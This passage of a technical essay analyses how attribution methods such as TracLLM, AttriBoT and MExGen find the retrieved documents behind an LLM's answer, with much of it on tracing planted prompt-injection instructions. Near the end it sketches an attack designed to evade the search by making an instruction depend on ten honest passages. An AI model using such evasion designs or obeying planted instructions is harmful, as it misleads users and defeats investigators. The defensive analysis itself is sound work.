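2. Compute a score for each group as if it were a single document.
3. Keep the $K$ groups with the highest scores and prune the others. The pruned documents stay out of the context in all later calls.
4. If every remaining group is a single document, report those documents. Otherwise, halve each group that has more than one document and return to step 2.

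Leave-one-out, the single-document score and the Shapley value can all rank the groups. The Shapley value suits the task best because it is positive both for groups that are all required for the answer and for groups that are each enough on their own. Wang and colleagues prove that in both cases the search returns every source if $K$ is at least the number of sources.

### A search through 16 documents

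Suppose $K$ is 2 and the answer needs documents 3 and 12 together. The value function $v$ is again the exact-match indicator. Two halvings give four groups of four documents. If the groups are added one at a time, $v$ rises from 0 to 1 once both documents 1–4 and documents 9–12 have been added. Each of these two groups is the later one in half of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. The other two groups never change $v$, so their Shapley values are 0.

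| Round | Shapley value of each group | Groups kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4: 1/2; 5–8: 0; 9–12: 1/2; 13–16: 0 | 1–4 and 9–12 |
| 2 | 1–2: 0; 3–4: 1/2; 9–10: 0; 11–12: 1/2 | 3–4 and 11–12 |
| 3 | 3: 1/2; 4: 0; 11: 0; 12: 1/2 | 3 and 12 |

Single-document scores could not have guided this search. All four would have been 0 in the first round, so the choice of groups to prune would have been arbitrary.

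Computing the exact Shapley values of four groups requires $v$ for all $2^4=16$ combinations of them, so three rounds take at most 48 calls. Some contexts recur between rounds. For example, groups 1–2 and 3–4 together make up group 1–4 from the round before. Reusing the stored results for these contexts reduces the total to 40 calls.

Leave-one-out solves the same problem in 17 calls, one on the full context and one for each removal. It works because both documents are necessary. But its calls double whenever the context doubles, while TracLLM needs only one more round of 16. The table counts both the calls and the documents that the model has to process in them, without reusing any results:

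| Documents in context | Leave-one-out: calls | Documents processed | TracLLM, $K=2$: calls | Documents processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17 | 256 | 48 | 224 |
| 64 | 65 | 4,096 | 80 | 992 |
| 128 | 129 | 16,384 | 96 | 2,016 |
| 256 | 257 | 65,536 | 112 | 4,064 |

TracLLM starts to reduce the number of model calls when the context has somewhere between 64 and 128 documents. It starts to reduce the total number of documents processed at about 16, because most of its calls are on small parts of the context.

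Now suppose that documents 3 and 12 each suffice alone. Leave-one-out then scores both 0 in a context of any length, while every number in TracLLM's trace stays the same. Shapley values computed directly on the 16 documents are therefore a fairer comparison. Computing them exactly would take 65,536 calls. The 48 calls used by the group search are enough for only three random orders, and in each order only one of the two documents gets credit. With probability 1/4, the same document gets the credit all three times, and the other ties at 0 with the 14 irrelevant ones.

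Wang and colleagues also tried the search on the advice to put glue in pizza sauce. They collected 303 comments from the Reddit thread and used Llama 3.1-8B instead of Google's model. With $K=1$, TracLLM returned the joke comment. A search with $K=1$ is close to binary splitting, except that it scores both halves instead of testing one. For 303 comments, it takes at most nine rounds, and computing exact Shapley values would require at most 20 different contexts.

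### The cost in calls and in tokens

With larger $K$, exact Shapley values become too expensive. Ten groups have 1,024 combinations. TracLLM then estimates the values from $e$ random orders, with one call per group in each order. There are at most $2K$ groups in a round, so a round takes at most $2Ke$ calls. The groups halve in size each time, so there are about $\log_2(n/K)$ rounds. The total is about

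$$2Ke\,\log_2(n/K),$$

which Wang and colleagues write as $O(K e\log n)$. Direct Shapley sampling takes $en$ calls.

For 200 documents with $K=5$ and $e=20$, the first three halvings give eight groups of 25 documents. From then on, the search keeps five groups and halves them:

| Round | Groups scored | Documents per group | Documents still in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 25 | 200 |
| 2 | 10 | 12–13 | 125 |
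| 3 | 10 | 6–7 | 60–65 |
| 4 | 10 | 3–4 | 30–35 |
| 5 | 10 | 1–2 | 15–20 |
| 6 | up to 10 | 1 | 5–10 |

That makes about 58 group scores, not many more than the 46 tests that repeated binary splitting needs for five sources. But each score takes 20 calls because it requires estimating a Shapley value, so the search takes roughly 1,160 calls, compared with 4,000 for direct sampling.

The saving in tokens is larger, because the contexts shrink. Suppose each document has $L$ tokens. After $t$ halvings, a group has about $Ln/2^t$ tokens. During one random order, the context grows from one group to $2K$ groups, so the model processes about $2K^2$ groups in total. Over $e$ orders, a round therefore costs about

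$$2K^2e\cdot\frac{Ln}{2^t}$$

tokens. Each round costs half as much as the one before. Scoring begins when $2^t$ first exceeds $K$, so the terms $1/2^t$ add up to between $1/K$ and $2/K$. The whole search thus takes $O(KeLn)$ tokens, with a constant of about 2. Direct sampling takes about $eLn^2/2$, because its contexts contain half of the documents on average. The ratio between the two is roughly $n/4K$. In the example with 200 documents, it predicts a tenfold saving. Adding up the rounds in the table gives about 45,000 documents processed, compared with 402,000 for direct sampling, which is a ninefold saving.

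Wang and colleagues timed both methods with 20 random orders and $K=5$, so we can check this ratio against their measurements. NQ contains questions from web searches, NarrativeQA contains questions about long stories, and QMSum contains questions about meeting transcripts.

| Context | Documents | Predicted ratio, $n/4K$ | Measured ratio of times |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 50 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| QMSum | about 106 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
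| MuSiQue | about 112 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| NarrativeQA | about 184 | 9.2 | 6.6 |
| Synthetic text of 40,000 words | 400 | 20 | 18 |

The last figure comes from a single context. The measured ratios are all somewhat lower than predicted, partly because TracLLM's time includes two more searches that use other scores, and partly because each call has a fixed overhead. Still, the formula predicts the trend correctly. TracLLM saves a lot of time when the context is long and $K$ is small, but cuts the time by only about half when a search engine returns 50 passages.

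Even with the saving, the search is slow. With a model of 8 billion parameters, it took 404 seconds for an answer from MuSiQue and 645 seconds for one from NarrativeQA. Wang and colleagues recommend it for work where speed matters little, such as finding out how an attack succeeded.

### Averaging only the largest effects

The Shapley value averages over all orders, including those in which adding a document could not raise $v$, so the two statements about Alice, Bob and Charlie get only 1/2 each. TracLLM therefore averages only the largest 20 percent of a group's marginal effects, which are the rises in $v$ from adding the group to the context. With 20 orders, it averages the four largest, and each statement then almost always scores 1.

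The change is bigger for documents that are each enough on their own. If five such documents are in five different groups, each group has a Shapley value of 0.2, but the average of its four largest effects has an expected value of about 0.83.

Wang and colleagues call this step denoising, but it also lets noise raise the scores of irrelevant groups. In a real model, the effect of an irrelevant group varies around zero. Averaging all 20 effects mostly cancels this variation, but averaging only the four largest gives an irrelevant group a score about 1.3 standard deviations above zero if the variation is normally distributed. The step therefore helps only if the sources' effects are much larger than the noise. This is probably why Wang and colleagues chose the top 20 percent over the top 5 percent, which they found less stable and which, with 20 orders, is only the single largest effect.

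The gain depends on the setting in the ablations, which change one part of the method at a time. On MuSiQue with three planted instructions, precision and recall rise only slightly as the fraction falls from 100 percent. On NQ with five planted documents, the step raises both from 0.78 to 0.90. The larger gain on NQ fits the calculation for five documents that each suffice.

### Combining several scores

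TracLLM also runs the whole search three times, once with each of the three scores. Each search returns $K$ documents with their scores and gives every other document a score of 0. A document's final score is the highest of its three, and TracLLM reports the $K$ documents with the highest final scores.

For 200 documents and $K=5$, the two additional searches add about a tenth to the calls and tokens of the Shapley search. The Shapley search takes 1,160 calls, the one using single-document scores takes 58, and the one using leave-one-out scores takes about 64, including one call per round on all the remaining documents.

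Taking the maximum makes sense because leave-one-out and the single-document score miss different patterns, and the Shapley estimate can be poor for either pattern when it uses few random orders. But one misleading score can then be enough to put a document in the report. If the model often guesses the answer without any context, an irrelevant passage can have a single-document score of 0.5, which is higher than the Shapley value of each of five planted copies. Leave-one-out scores also tend to be smaller than the other two, so Wang and colleagues multiply them by 2 before taking the maximum. They report that the exact factor matters little.

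In tests on MuSiQue with one, three and five planted instructions, either whole or split across two passages, and with 5, 10 and 20 random orders, no single score was best throughout. The combination did about as well as the best single score in each setting, or better. An investigator who knew the pattern in advance could use one score and skip the other searches, but the pattern is usually unknown.

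### Choosing $K$ and repeating the search

$K$ determines the number of documents in the report, and doubling it roughly doubles the model calls and tokens used. In the MuSiQue ablation, a larger $K$ raises recall and lowers precision, as expected when the number of planted documents stays fixed.

An attacker may plant more than $K$ documents, so Wang and colleagues repeat the search. After each run, they remove the $K$ reported documents and check whether the model still gives the answer. If it does, they search the remaining documents. They stop when the answer changes and report the documents from all runs. Zeller similarly suggests repeating delta debugging on what is left, but each of his runs removes one minimal set rather than $K$ documents.

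With ten planted instructions and $K=5$, the search stopped after 2.11 runs on average. Precision was 0.93 and recall 0.80, and removing the reported passages lowered the attack's success rate from 0.79 to 0.01. These averages imply about 12 planted passages per context, counting both halves of instructions that a passage boundary split in two. The search left about a fifth of the planted passages in place, many of which may have been fragments that could not produce the wrong answer on their own.

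The stopping rule works well when each document is enough to support the answer on its own. If an answer needs eight documents together, removing any five of them makes the answer unsupported, and the search stops with three sources unreported. Choosing a larger $K$ at the start avoids this, but requires proportionally more model calls.

The size of a document also affects the measured accuracy. Wang and colleagues divided the same texts in three ways and reported five units each time:

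| Unit | Precision | Recall | Attack success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage of 100 words | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Paragraph | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Sentence | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.01 |

The attack succeeded 77 percent of the time before the removals. Precision is low for paragraphs because the report lists five and, judging by the figures, only about three per context contained planted text, which limits precision to about 0.6. For sentences, there were more planted sentences than the report could list. The success rates after removal are nearly the same for all three, which suggests that the search found the text that mattered in each case.

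The method also works with black-box access, using BLEU scores. With GPT-4o-mini and three planted instructions, precision was 0.66 and recall 0.90, slightly higher than for the five models whose probabilities Wang and colleagues could read. But the method makes more than a thousand calls, and generating a new answer in each one is expensive.

### Scoring paragraphs, then their sentences

TracLLM cuts the context into equal parts, regardless of the text's structure. Texts are usually divided into paragraphs, and sentences in the same paragraph tend to be about the same thing. The hierarchical step in AttriBoT, Liu and colleagues' set of techniques for approximating leave-one-out quickly, uses this structure in two stages. It first removes each paragraph in turn and measures how far the log-probability of the answer drops. It then keeps the fraction $\beta$ of paragraphs with the largest drops,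 joins them into a shorter context and computes the leave-one-out score of each sentence in it.

Suppose there are $n$ sentences in paragraphs of $H$ sentences each. The first stage makes $n/H$ calls on $n-H$ sentences, and the second makes $\beta n$ calls on $\beta n-1$ sentences. Ordinary leave-one-out makes $n$ calls on $n-1$ sentences. The speed-up is therefore

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{\frac{n}{H}(n-H)+\beta n(\beta n-1)}=\frac{n-1}{\left(\beta^2+\frac1H\right)n-\beta-1}.$$

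For an article with ten paragraphs of five sentences each, where the search keeps two paragraphs, $n=50$, $H=5$ and $\beta=0.2$. The first stage takes 10 calls on 45 sentences each and the second takes 10 calls on 9 sentences each, so the model processes 540 sentences in total. Leave-one-out takes 50 calls on 49 sentences each, or 2,450 sentences, so the speed-up is about 4.5.

If the number of paragraphs kept stays constant while the context grows, the speed-up approaches $H$. Larger groups leave more for the second stage to process, so they are not always better. For 200 sentences with two groups kept, groups of 5, 10, 20 and 40 sentences give speed-ups of 5.0, 9.5, 11.8 and 5.6. For text without paragraphs, Liu and colleagues suggest groups of about ten sentences.

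AttriBoT also recommends keeping three to five paragraphs or sentences when only a small part of the context is relevant to the question. Its experiments confirm that with a higher $\beta$, the scores agree better with exact leave-one-out but take longer to compute. In the ten-paragraph article, the speed-up is only 3.7 times when keeping three paragraphs and 2.3 times when keeping five. AttriBoT's overall speed-up of more than 300 times comes mostly from using smaller models.

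Pruning whole paragraphs is safe only if an influential sentence makes its paragraph influential. Liu and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles and whose contexts include irrelevant paragraphs. For each paragraph, they compared the drop from removing all of it with the sum of the drops from removing each of its sentences. The correlation was 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship, which strongly supports pruning on similar texts. But a high correlation across many paragraphs can hide the rare ones whose sentences repeat each other. If two sentences in a paragraph both state the date that the user asked for, removing the paragraph has a large effect, but removing either sentence alone has almost no effect. The first stage then keeps the paragraph, but the second stage finds no influential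 sentence in it.

If the repeated sentences are in different paragraphs, even the first stage can prune both. Liu and colleagues recommend removing duplicates from the context before starting. That helps when a search engine returns identical passages, but it wouldn't have helped with the injected instruction and the honest page about *Andor*, which have the same effect on the answer but different text.

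### Refining without pruning

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also moves from large units to small ones, but leaves the full context in place. Its method, MExGen, divides a text into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. If the context consists of retrieved documents, these can form the top level. To form phrases, MExGen uses a parser to identify which words depend on which, then cuts the resulting tree into pieces below a maximum length and merges some of the shortest ones. The user can exclude parts such as punctuation or the fixed wording of a prompt.

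After scoring the units at one level, MExGen rescales the scores $\xi_s$ to run from −1 to 1:

$$\psi_s = 2\,\frac{\xi_s-\min\xi}{\max\xi-\min\xi}-1.$$

MExGen then divides a unit further only if $\psi_s$ is at least a threshold $\phi$ and is among the $k$ highest scores. Suppose four paragraphs have scores of 0.9, 0.4, 0.05 and 0. The rescaled scores are 1, −0.11, −0.89 and −1. With a threshold of 0, MExGen refines only the first paragraph, even if $k$ is 3. TracLLM would keep three groups in every round, however far apart their scores were. But the rescaled maximum is always 1, so MExGen refines the top paragraph even when no paragraph has much effect.

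MExGen keeps the paragraphs it doesn't refine in the context as whole units, so a sentence's score still reflects the full context, including any distant paragraph that the sentence works together with. However, the contexts don't get shorter from one round to the next. For example, with 200 sentences in 20 equal paragraphs, leave-one-out scoring takes 20 calls in the first round. Refining two paragraphs takes 20 more, one for each of their sentences, since the scores of the other 18 paragraphs carry over. AttriBoT makes the same number of calls, but each call in its second round includes only 19 sentences, compared with 199 for MExGen.

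The following table compares the methods on 200 documents, leaving out calls needed only as a baseline. For AttriBoT and MExGen, the documents are sentences in paragraphs of ten.

| Method | Calls | Documents processed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Shapley sampling, 20 orders | 4,000 | 402,000 |
| TracLLM with Shapley values, $K=5$, 20 orders | about 1,160 | about 45,000 |
| Leave-one-out | 200 | 39,800 |
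| MExGen with leave-one-out, two paragraphs refined | 40 | 7,780 |
| AttriBoT's hierarchical step, two paragraphs kept | 40 | 4,180 |
| TracLLM with leave-one-out, $K=5$ | about 58 | about 3,600 |

The choice of score affects the amount of compute more than the way of splitting does. With leave-one-out scores, all three group searches use a small fraction of the compute of ordinary leave-one-out. TracLLM with Shapley values uses about as much compute as ordinary leave-one-out, but it lets the investigator find documents that can replace one another.

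MExGen also offers two scores between these extremes, both of which take a number of calls proportional to the number of units. C-LIME removes a few random units at a time and fits a linear formula to the results, with 5 or 10 calls per unit. L-SHAP computes a local version of the Shapley value. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the same work, gives its formula. For each unit, L-SHAP uses only removals among the $M$ units on either side, and only up to a fixed number of them at once, so the number of calls per unit is constant. But if two documents that each suffice are more than $M$ units apart, L-SHAP never removes both, and it gives each a score near 0, as leave-one-out does.

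Monteiro Paes and colleagues evaluated MExGen on news summaries and on SQuAD, a set of questions about single Wikipedia paragraphs. They removed up to a fifth of the tokens, starting with the highest-ranked text, and measured how far support for the original output fell. A larger area under the curve of these drops means the method ranked influential text higher. They mainly compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, which groups neighbouring tokens and gives each group one score. PartitionSHAP had at least as many model calls as MExGen.

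MExGen did better than PartitionSHAP in seven of eight combinations of dataset and model. With Llama-3-8B on SQuAD, the area was 57.0 for L-SHAP, 56.4 for C-LIME and 54.9 for leave-one-out, against 38.5 for PartitionSHAP. With the same model on XSum, a set of short news summaries, the areas were 22.2, 22.4 and 22.1, in the same order, against 20.2. The exception was Flan-UL2 on longer summaries, where PartitionSHAP reached 33.2 and the MExGen versions about 32. Leave-one-out came close to L-SHAP and C-LIME throughout, even though C-LIME needs 5 to 10 times as many calls. Leave-one-out may therefore be enough when few passages in the context repeat each other.

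MExGen also ranked parts of the text better than the models did when Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked them which parts had mattered. For the 8-billion-parameter Granite-3.3 on the longer summaries, the area was 17.3 with C-LIME and 7.1 with the model's own ranking. For the much larger DeepSeek-V3, measured through its output text alone, the areas were much closer, at 14.1 and 13.5 respectively.

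With black-box access, the ranking depends on how one compares the texts. On XSum, C-LIME scores based on BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, had a rank correlation of 0.58 with scores based on log-probability. A multi-level search could therefore refine different paragraphs depending on the measure. In a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, 64 percent preferred the explanations based on BERTScore and 31 percent preferred those based on log-probability. However, the survey measured which explanations people found convincing, and the removal curves are better evidence of which text affected the output.

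These results support the combination of scoring and refinement, but they are weaker evidence for refinement alone. In the comparison with CaptumLIME, an existing implementation of the regression approach, both methods used the same units, so MExGen's advantage there came from how it scored them. The texts were also much shorter than a context of 200 passages. In a SQuAD paragraph, the first round scores a few sentences, each making up a large part of the context, whereas in a long context it has to detect one influential sentence inside a large group.

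## When does group search keep the true sources, and when does it lose them?

Group search can report a source only if the source's group survives every round. Wang and colleagues prove that every source's group does survive under four assumptions, which make up Proposition 1 of *TracLLM*:

1. The answer follows one of two patterns. Either it appears exactly when all sources are present (a unanimity game), or it appears exactly when at least one of them is (an existence game).
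2. The value function $v$ is the exact-match indicator.
3. The search ranks groups by their exact Shapley values.
4. $K$, the number of groups kept in each round, is at least the number of sources.

The first assumption is strong because the pattern must hold for every subset of the context. It fails if the model would give the same answer without any documents, if its output varies between identical calls, or if removing some documents changes how it interprets the others.

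### Why the proposition holds

The proof is by induction. It shows that if the groups contain every source before a round, they still do after it.

1. At the start, the groups make up the whole context, so they contain every source.
2. A group without a source scores zero. In both patterns $v$ depends only on which sources are present, so adding this group never changes it.
3. A group with a source scores above zero. If each source suffices, the group raises $v$ from 0 to 1 in every order in which it comes first. If the answer needs all sources, the group does so in every order in which it comes last, because the groups before it lack at least one source. No order gives the group a negative effect, since adding documents never destroys the answer in either pattern.
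4. The number of groups with a source cannot exceed the number of sources, which is at most $K$. The $K$ highest scores therefore include all of these groups, and the search prunes only groups that scored zero.

Splitting a group discards no documents, so the same argument applies to each later round until every group is a single document. When $m$ groups contain sources, each of them scores $1/m$. With $K=5$ and at most five sources, the scores of groups with and without a source therefore differ by at least 0.2.

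In practice, TracLLM doesn't meet these assumptions, because it uses probabilities and only 20 random orders. Averaging only the largest fifth of the effects would not by itself invalidate the proof, because every effect of a group without a source is zero.

Part of the guarantee extends to any pattern in which adding documents never destroys the answer. With exact Shapley values, a group in such a pattern scores zero only if it changes $v$ in no combination of the current groups, so pruning it preserves the answer. If $K$ is at least the number of documents that can affect the answer, the final $K$ documents still produce it, but the search may have lost other sources.

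### A source that works alone next to one that needs a partner

Suppose the answer requires either documents A and B together or document C alone. The context has eight documents, $K$ is 3, A is document 1, C is document 2, and B is document 7. The search begins with four pairs. Documents 1–2 alone produce the answer because they include C, and no combination of the other pairs does. Adding documents 7–8 therefore never changes $v$, so B's pair scores 0, like the two irrelevant pairs.

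The search keeps three of the four pairs, so if it breaks ties at random, it keeps B's pair with probability 2/3. In that case, C scores 2/3 in the next round, A and B score 1/6 each, and the other documents score 0, so the search finds all three sources. If the search drops B's pair, then without B, A also scores 0, and the search reports C and two documents chosen at random.

The search only splits groups, so documents that start in different groups can't cause this problem later. With 200 documents in random order and $K=5$, the first round has eight groups of 25, and C shares its group with exactly one of A and B in about 21 percent of arrangements. Switching to leave-one-out or the single-document score doesn't help, because both also give B's group 0.

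Random regrouping helps. The investigator repeats the search with randomly chosen groups, keeping each document in its original place in the context. Leaving aside sources that survive by a tie, the chance that both searches fail is about 4 percent. The second search takes another 1,160 calls with 20 random orders. Doubling $K$ to 10 makes the first groups smaller and needs only about 760 extra calls, but it only halves the risk, to about 11 percent.

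### Effects that cancel

Group search can also lose a source when another document in the same group offsets its effect. The log-odds of an answer with probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Suppose they are −3 without any documents, a probability of about 0.05. Document Q raises them by 6, P raises them by 3 and N lowers them by 3, so the full context gives log-odds of 3 and a probability of about 0.95. Removing P alone lowers the probability to 0.5, so P is clearly a source.

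If P and N share a group, however, adding or removing the group doesn't change the probability. The group's Shapley value and leave-one-out score are both 0, and its single-document score is 0.05, the same as for an empty context, so the search prunes P along with N.

Engineers have the same problem when they screen many experimental variables in groups. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) calls a bias that makes an important variable look unimportant "cancellation". Sequential bifurcation, a screening method that repeatedly halves groups, avoids cancellation by assuming that all effects have the same sign. That assumption is unsafe for retrieved documents, which often contradict each other.

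The order of the documents matters here because a correction often follows the claim it corrects. When the search divides 200 documents into eight consecutive groups of 25, two neighbouring documents share a group in 96 percent of cases, compared with 12 percent for random groups. But random groups also separate the two halves of an instruction split by a passage boundary. Consecutive groups usually keep these halves together until the last rounds, so even the single-document score can find their group. With random groups, that score usually misses both halves from the first round on.

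### Copies scored by leave-one-out

With leave-one-out scores, TracLLM's search can miss copies just as AttriBoT's hierarchical step can miss repeated sentences, because removing one copy leaves the other to support the answer. Suppose documents 3 and 4 of eight each suffice and $K$ is 2. The pair 3–4 survives the first round, but after the split all four remaining documents score 0, and the search picks two of them at random. It reports both copies with probability 1/6 and neither with probability 1/6. If the copies are documents 3 and 7 instead, every group scores 0 from the first round on.

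Experiments confirm that copies weaken removal tests, though most of these experiments did not remove documents in groups. When Wang and colleagues planted five copies of an instruction in texts from MuSiQue, ordinary leave-one-out found 13 percent of the planted passages, while the single-document score found 77 percent. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a filter for questions about document pages. The filter masks each element of the page in turn, picks the one whose removal makes the answer least likely, and discards ambiguous cases. It kept 78 of 115 questions whose fact appeared once on the page, but only 11 of 30 whose fact had a copy.

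Partial and near-duplicate copies can hide a source, just as exact duplicates can. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) adds such copies of retrieved passages to imitate the overlap in search engine results, and finds that attribution methods based on marginal effects fail on them. The model's own knowledge can hide a source in the same way, as *Cited but Unused* (2026) points out.

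The remedy that takes the least compute is to add a search with single-document scores, which needs about 58 short calls for 200 documents and $K=5$. Another is to leave out documents at random. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) does this for scores based on the model's attention weights, which also become diluted when several texts each suffice. It averages the scores over 30 random samples, each containing 40 percent of the texts. With two copies, a sample of this size contains exactly one of them 48 percent of the time, and leave-one-out would then find it. But each sample needs its own search, so single-document scores are the better choice for copies.

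### Too few places for the sources

If $K$ is too small, what the search loses depends on how the sources are spread across the groups. Suppose 16 documents contain three sources, in three different groups of four, and $K$ is 2. Each of these groups scores 1/3, and the search has to prune one of them, along with its source.

Missing the third source does little harm if each source alone is enough to produce the answer, because TracLLM repeats the search until the answer changes and finds the third source in a second run.

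If the answer needs all three sources, pruning one of them makes the answer impossible in every later call. All scores are then 0, and each of the other two sources has only a 1/4 chance of reaching the report. An investigator with one place too few can therefore lose all three sources.

The search can detect this without extra calls. In each round, the last call of every random order includes all remaining groups. If this call no longer produces the answer, the last pruning step removed something necessary, and the investigator can repeat that step with a larger $K$. Starting with $K=10$ instead of 5 would take the 760 extra calls every time.

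A search can also avoid choosing $K$. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) describes h-Shap, an earlier search that divides an image into smaller and smaller parts and keeps every part whose Shapley value exceeds a tolerance. Its analysis assumes that any one important part is enough. With documents, a tolerance would leave out the irrelevant ones that otherwise fill the empty places in a fixed-length report. But the tolerance would have to be low, because if ten groups share the credit equally, each scores only 0.1. The number of calls would also grow with the number of groups kept.

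Measured recall falls as the number of planted documents rises, but a small $K$ is only part of the reason. With $K=5$, Wang and colleagues report an average recall of 0.93 for one planted instruction, 0.89 for three and 0.79 for five. Passage boundaries often split the five instructions across more than $K$ passages. Five false documents planted in a database cannot exceed $K$, yet recall for them is still only 0.83. The search must have lost some of these documents for another reason, or some of them had little effect on the answer.

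### Too few random orders

Sampling is one possible reason. With the exact-match indicator, only one group gets the credit in each order. It is the first group with a source if each source suffices, and the last one if the answer needs all of them. If $m$ groups contain sources and the search samples $e$ orders, the probability that a given one of these groups never gets credit is

$$\left(1-\frac1m\right)^e.$$

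With five groups, this chance is 33 percent for 5 orders, 11 percent for 10 and 1.2 percent for 20. A group that gets no credit ties with the irrelevant ones. The risk adds up over the rounds. If five sources are in five separate groups in every round, a six-round search with $K=5$ and 20 orders loses at least one of them about a quarter of the time. If the answer needs all five, losing one makes the rest of the search useless.

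Wang and colleagues' results for Shapley values of single passages provide a rough check of the formula. On MuSiQue with five planted instructions, precision was 0.68 with 5 orders and 0.95 with 20, while the formula predicts 0.67 and 0.99. On NQ with five planted documents, precision was 0.82 with 10 orders and 0.89 with 20, while the formula predicts 0.89 and 0.99. The formula correctly predicts that precision rises with more orders, but sampling doesn't explain all the losses on NQ.

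Forty orders would reduce the risk for the whole search from a quarter to less than 1 percent, but would take another 1,160 calls. TracLLM's two additional searches address the same risk with far fewer calls. Every group that contains a source scores 1 in the single-document search if each source suffices on its own, and in the leave-one-out search if the answer needs all of them, so the two searches probably make up for many of the sampling errors.

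### Pruning changes what the model reads

Scores in later rounds come from a different context than the one the model had when it gave the answer. Suppose one page gives April 22 as the release date of *Andor*, a second reports a delay until June, and a third retracts that report. The model answers April 22 when given all three pages but would answer June without the retraction, so the retraction is a true source.

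When the three pages are in different groups, the group with the date has a Shapley value of 5/6, the group with the retraction 1/3, and the group with the false report −1/6. If eight documents are split into four pairs and $K$ is 2, the search correctly keeps the first two of these groups. This removes the false report, which leaves the retraction with nothing to retract. The page with the date now scores 1, while the retraction scores 0, the same as the two remaining irrelevant documents. The retraction is therefore kept with probability 1/3.

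A larger $K$ might keep the false report in the search for another round, but it would not prevent the problem in general. It is more effective to leave pruned documents in the context and only stop dividing them, as MExGen does. With leave-one-out scores, 200 documents and $K=5$, this still takes about 58 calls, but the model has to process about 11,000 documents in total instead of 3,600. Also, if the search has pruned one copy of a source, that copy stays in the context and makes the other look unnecessary.

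Group testing has a related problem when blood samples contain substances that interfere with the test. *Two Models of Nonadaptive Group Testing for Designing Screening Experiments* (2014) defines an inhibitor as an item that makes every test containing it negative. The false report acts as an inhibitor whenever the retraction is absent. *Non-Adaptive Group Testing with Inhibitors* (2014) tests random groups and compares how often the tests containing each item are positive. If each test included a random half of the documents, the answer would appear in 3/4 of the tests with the date, 1/2 of those with the retraction, 3/8 of those with an irrelevant document and 1/4 of those with the false report. These rates distinguish all three pages from the rest, but the gap between 1/2 and 3/8 is small, so reliably identifying the retraction among 200 documents would take a few hundred calls.

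Context length can also affect the scores. *AttnTrace* suggests that this may be one reason methods based on the answer's probability make mistakes. A shift that is the same for all groups doesn't change which ones the search keeps, because it only compares groups within a round.

### Two checks on the finished report

After the search, the investigator can make two more calls. The removal check takes the reported documents out of the full context, and the answer should disappear. The inclusion check keeps only the reported documents, and the answer should appear. The checks reveal different errors:

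| What the search lost | Does the removal check reveal it? | Does the inclusion check reveal it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, when C works alone | Yes, unless the report includes A or B | No | Calculation |
| A source cancelled by another document in its group | No | No | Calculation |
| One of several copies | Yes | No | Calculation and experiments |
| One of several sources that the answer needs together | Only if the report includes none of them | Yes | Calculation |
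| A retraction, after pruning the false report | No | No | Calculation |

The removal check works better when it removes only the documents with scores clearly above zero. If the search reports C and happens to fill an empty place with A, removing both also breaks up the pair A and B, so the answer disappears and the investigator wrongly concludes that the report is complete. Removing only C leaves the pair intact, so the answer survives.

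Neither check reveals the cancelled source or the lost retraction, because the model gives the same answer from the reported documents alone and a different one without them. Finding these two sources requires regrouping the documents at random or testing removals from the full context.

### Can an effective malicious text escape the search?

Wang and colleagues conclude from Proposition 1 that an attacker will find it hard to plant texts that are effective and also escape TracLLM. They add that, in theory, the search is more likely to find malicious texts the more effective they are. The first claim is correct for the two patterns in the proposition, and partly correct for other patterns in which adding documents never destroys the answer. In those other patterns, if $K$ is large enough and the Shapley values are exact, TracLLM reports at least one set of documents that produces the answer,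 so an attacker can't keep everything out of the report.

The second claim doesn't follow from the proposition. A text's effectiveness depends on what the model does with the full context, whereas the search depends on what the model does with many parts of that context. A text can therefore be fully effective in the full context but have no visible effect when the model sees only those parts.

The experiments support the claims for attacks that were not designed to evade the search. Across 13 attacks, each with three planted texts, recall ranged from 0.83 to 1.0, and removing the reported texts lowered the attacks' success rates to 8 percent or less. Wang and colleagues also tested pairs of texts that work only together, using GPT-4o-mini. TracLLM found 95 percent of these texts in one type of attack and 91 percent in another, compared with 14 and 36 percent for the single-document score.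 These tests cover both patterns in the proposition, but not mixtures of the two or effects that cancel.

Wang and colleagues didn't test attacks designed to evade TracLLM and rely on the proposition instead. In *AttnTrace*, Wang and colleagues did test such an attack and found their method robust, but it ranks texts by attention weights rather than pruning groups.

An attacker could exploit the limit on $K$. Suppose a planted instruction tells the model to give a false answer only if ten particular honest passages are also in the context. The attack would be just as effective in the full context, which contains all 11 required documents. But with $K=5$, the first round of the search would probably prune at least one of them, and all later scores would be 0. TracLLM's additional searches with the other two scores would also fail.

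This attack would work only if the model reliably followed such a complicated condition, and the attacker would have to predict which passages the system retrieves. More complicated attacks may also succeed less often. On MuSiQue with GPT-4o-mini, the pair of texts succeeded 65 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for three copies of a simple instruction. An investigator who used the inclusion check would notice that the reported documents don't produce the answer. Leave-one-out on the full context would then give all 11 documents a score of 1, but this would take 200 long calls.

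## Can random removals and regression find the sources with fewer calls?

A group search cannot recover a source that it prunes too early. Regression avoids this risk by pruning nothing. The investigator repeatedly removes a random set of documents and records how strongly the model still supports the answer, then fits a simple formula that predicts this support from which documents are present. This formula is the surrogate model, and its weights are the documents' scores.

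ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Keep each of the $n$ documents with probability one half, independently of the others.
2. Score the original answer in one model call and convert its probability to log-odds $y$.
3. Repeat this for $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$.
4. Find the constant $b$ and the document weights $w_i$ that minimize

$$\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{j=1}^m\Bigl(y_j-b-\sum_{i\in S_j}w_i\Bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^n|w_i|.$$

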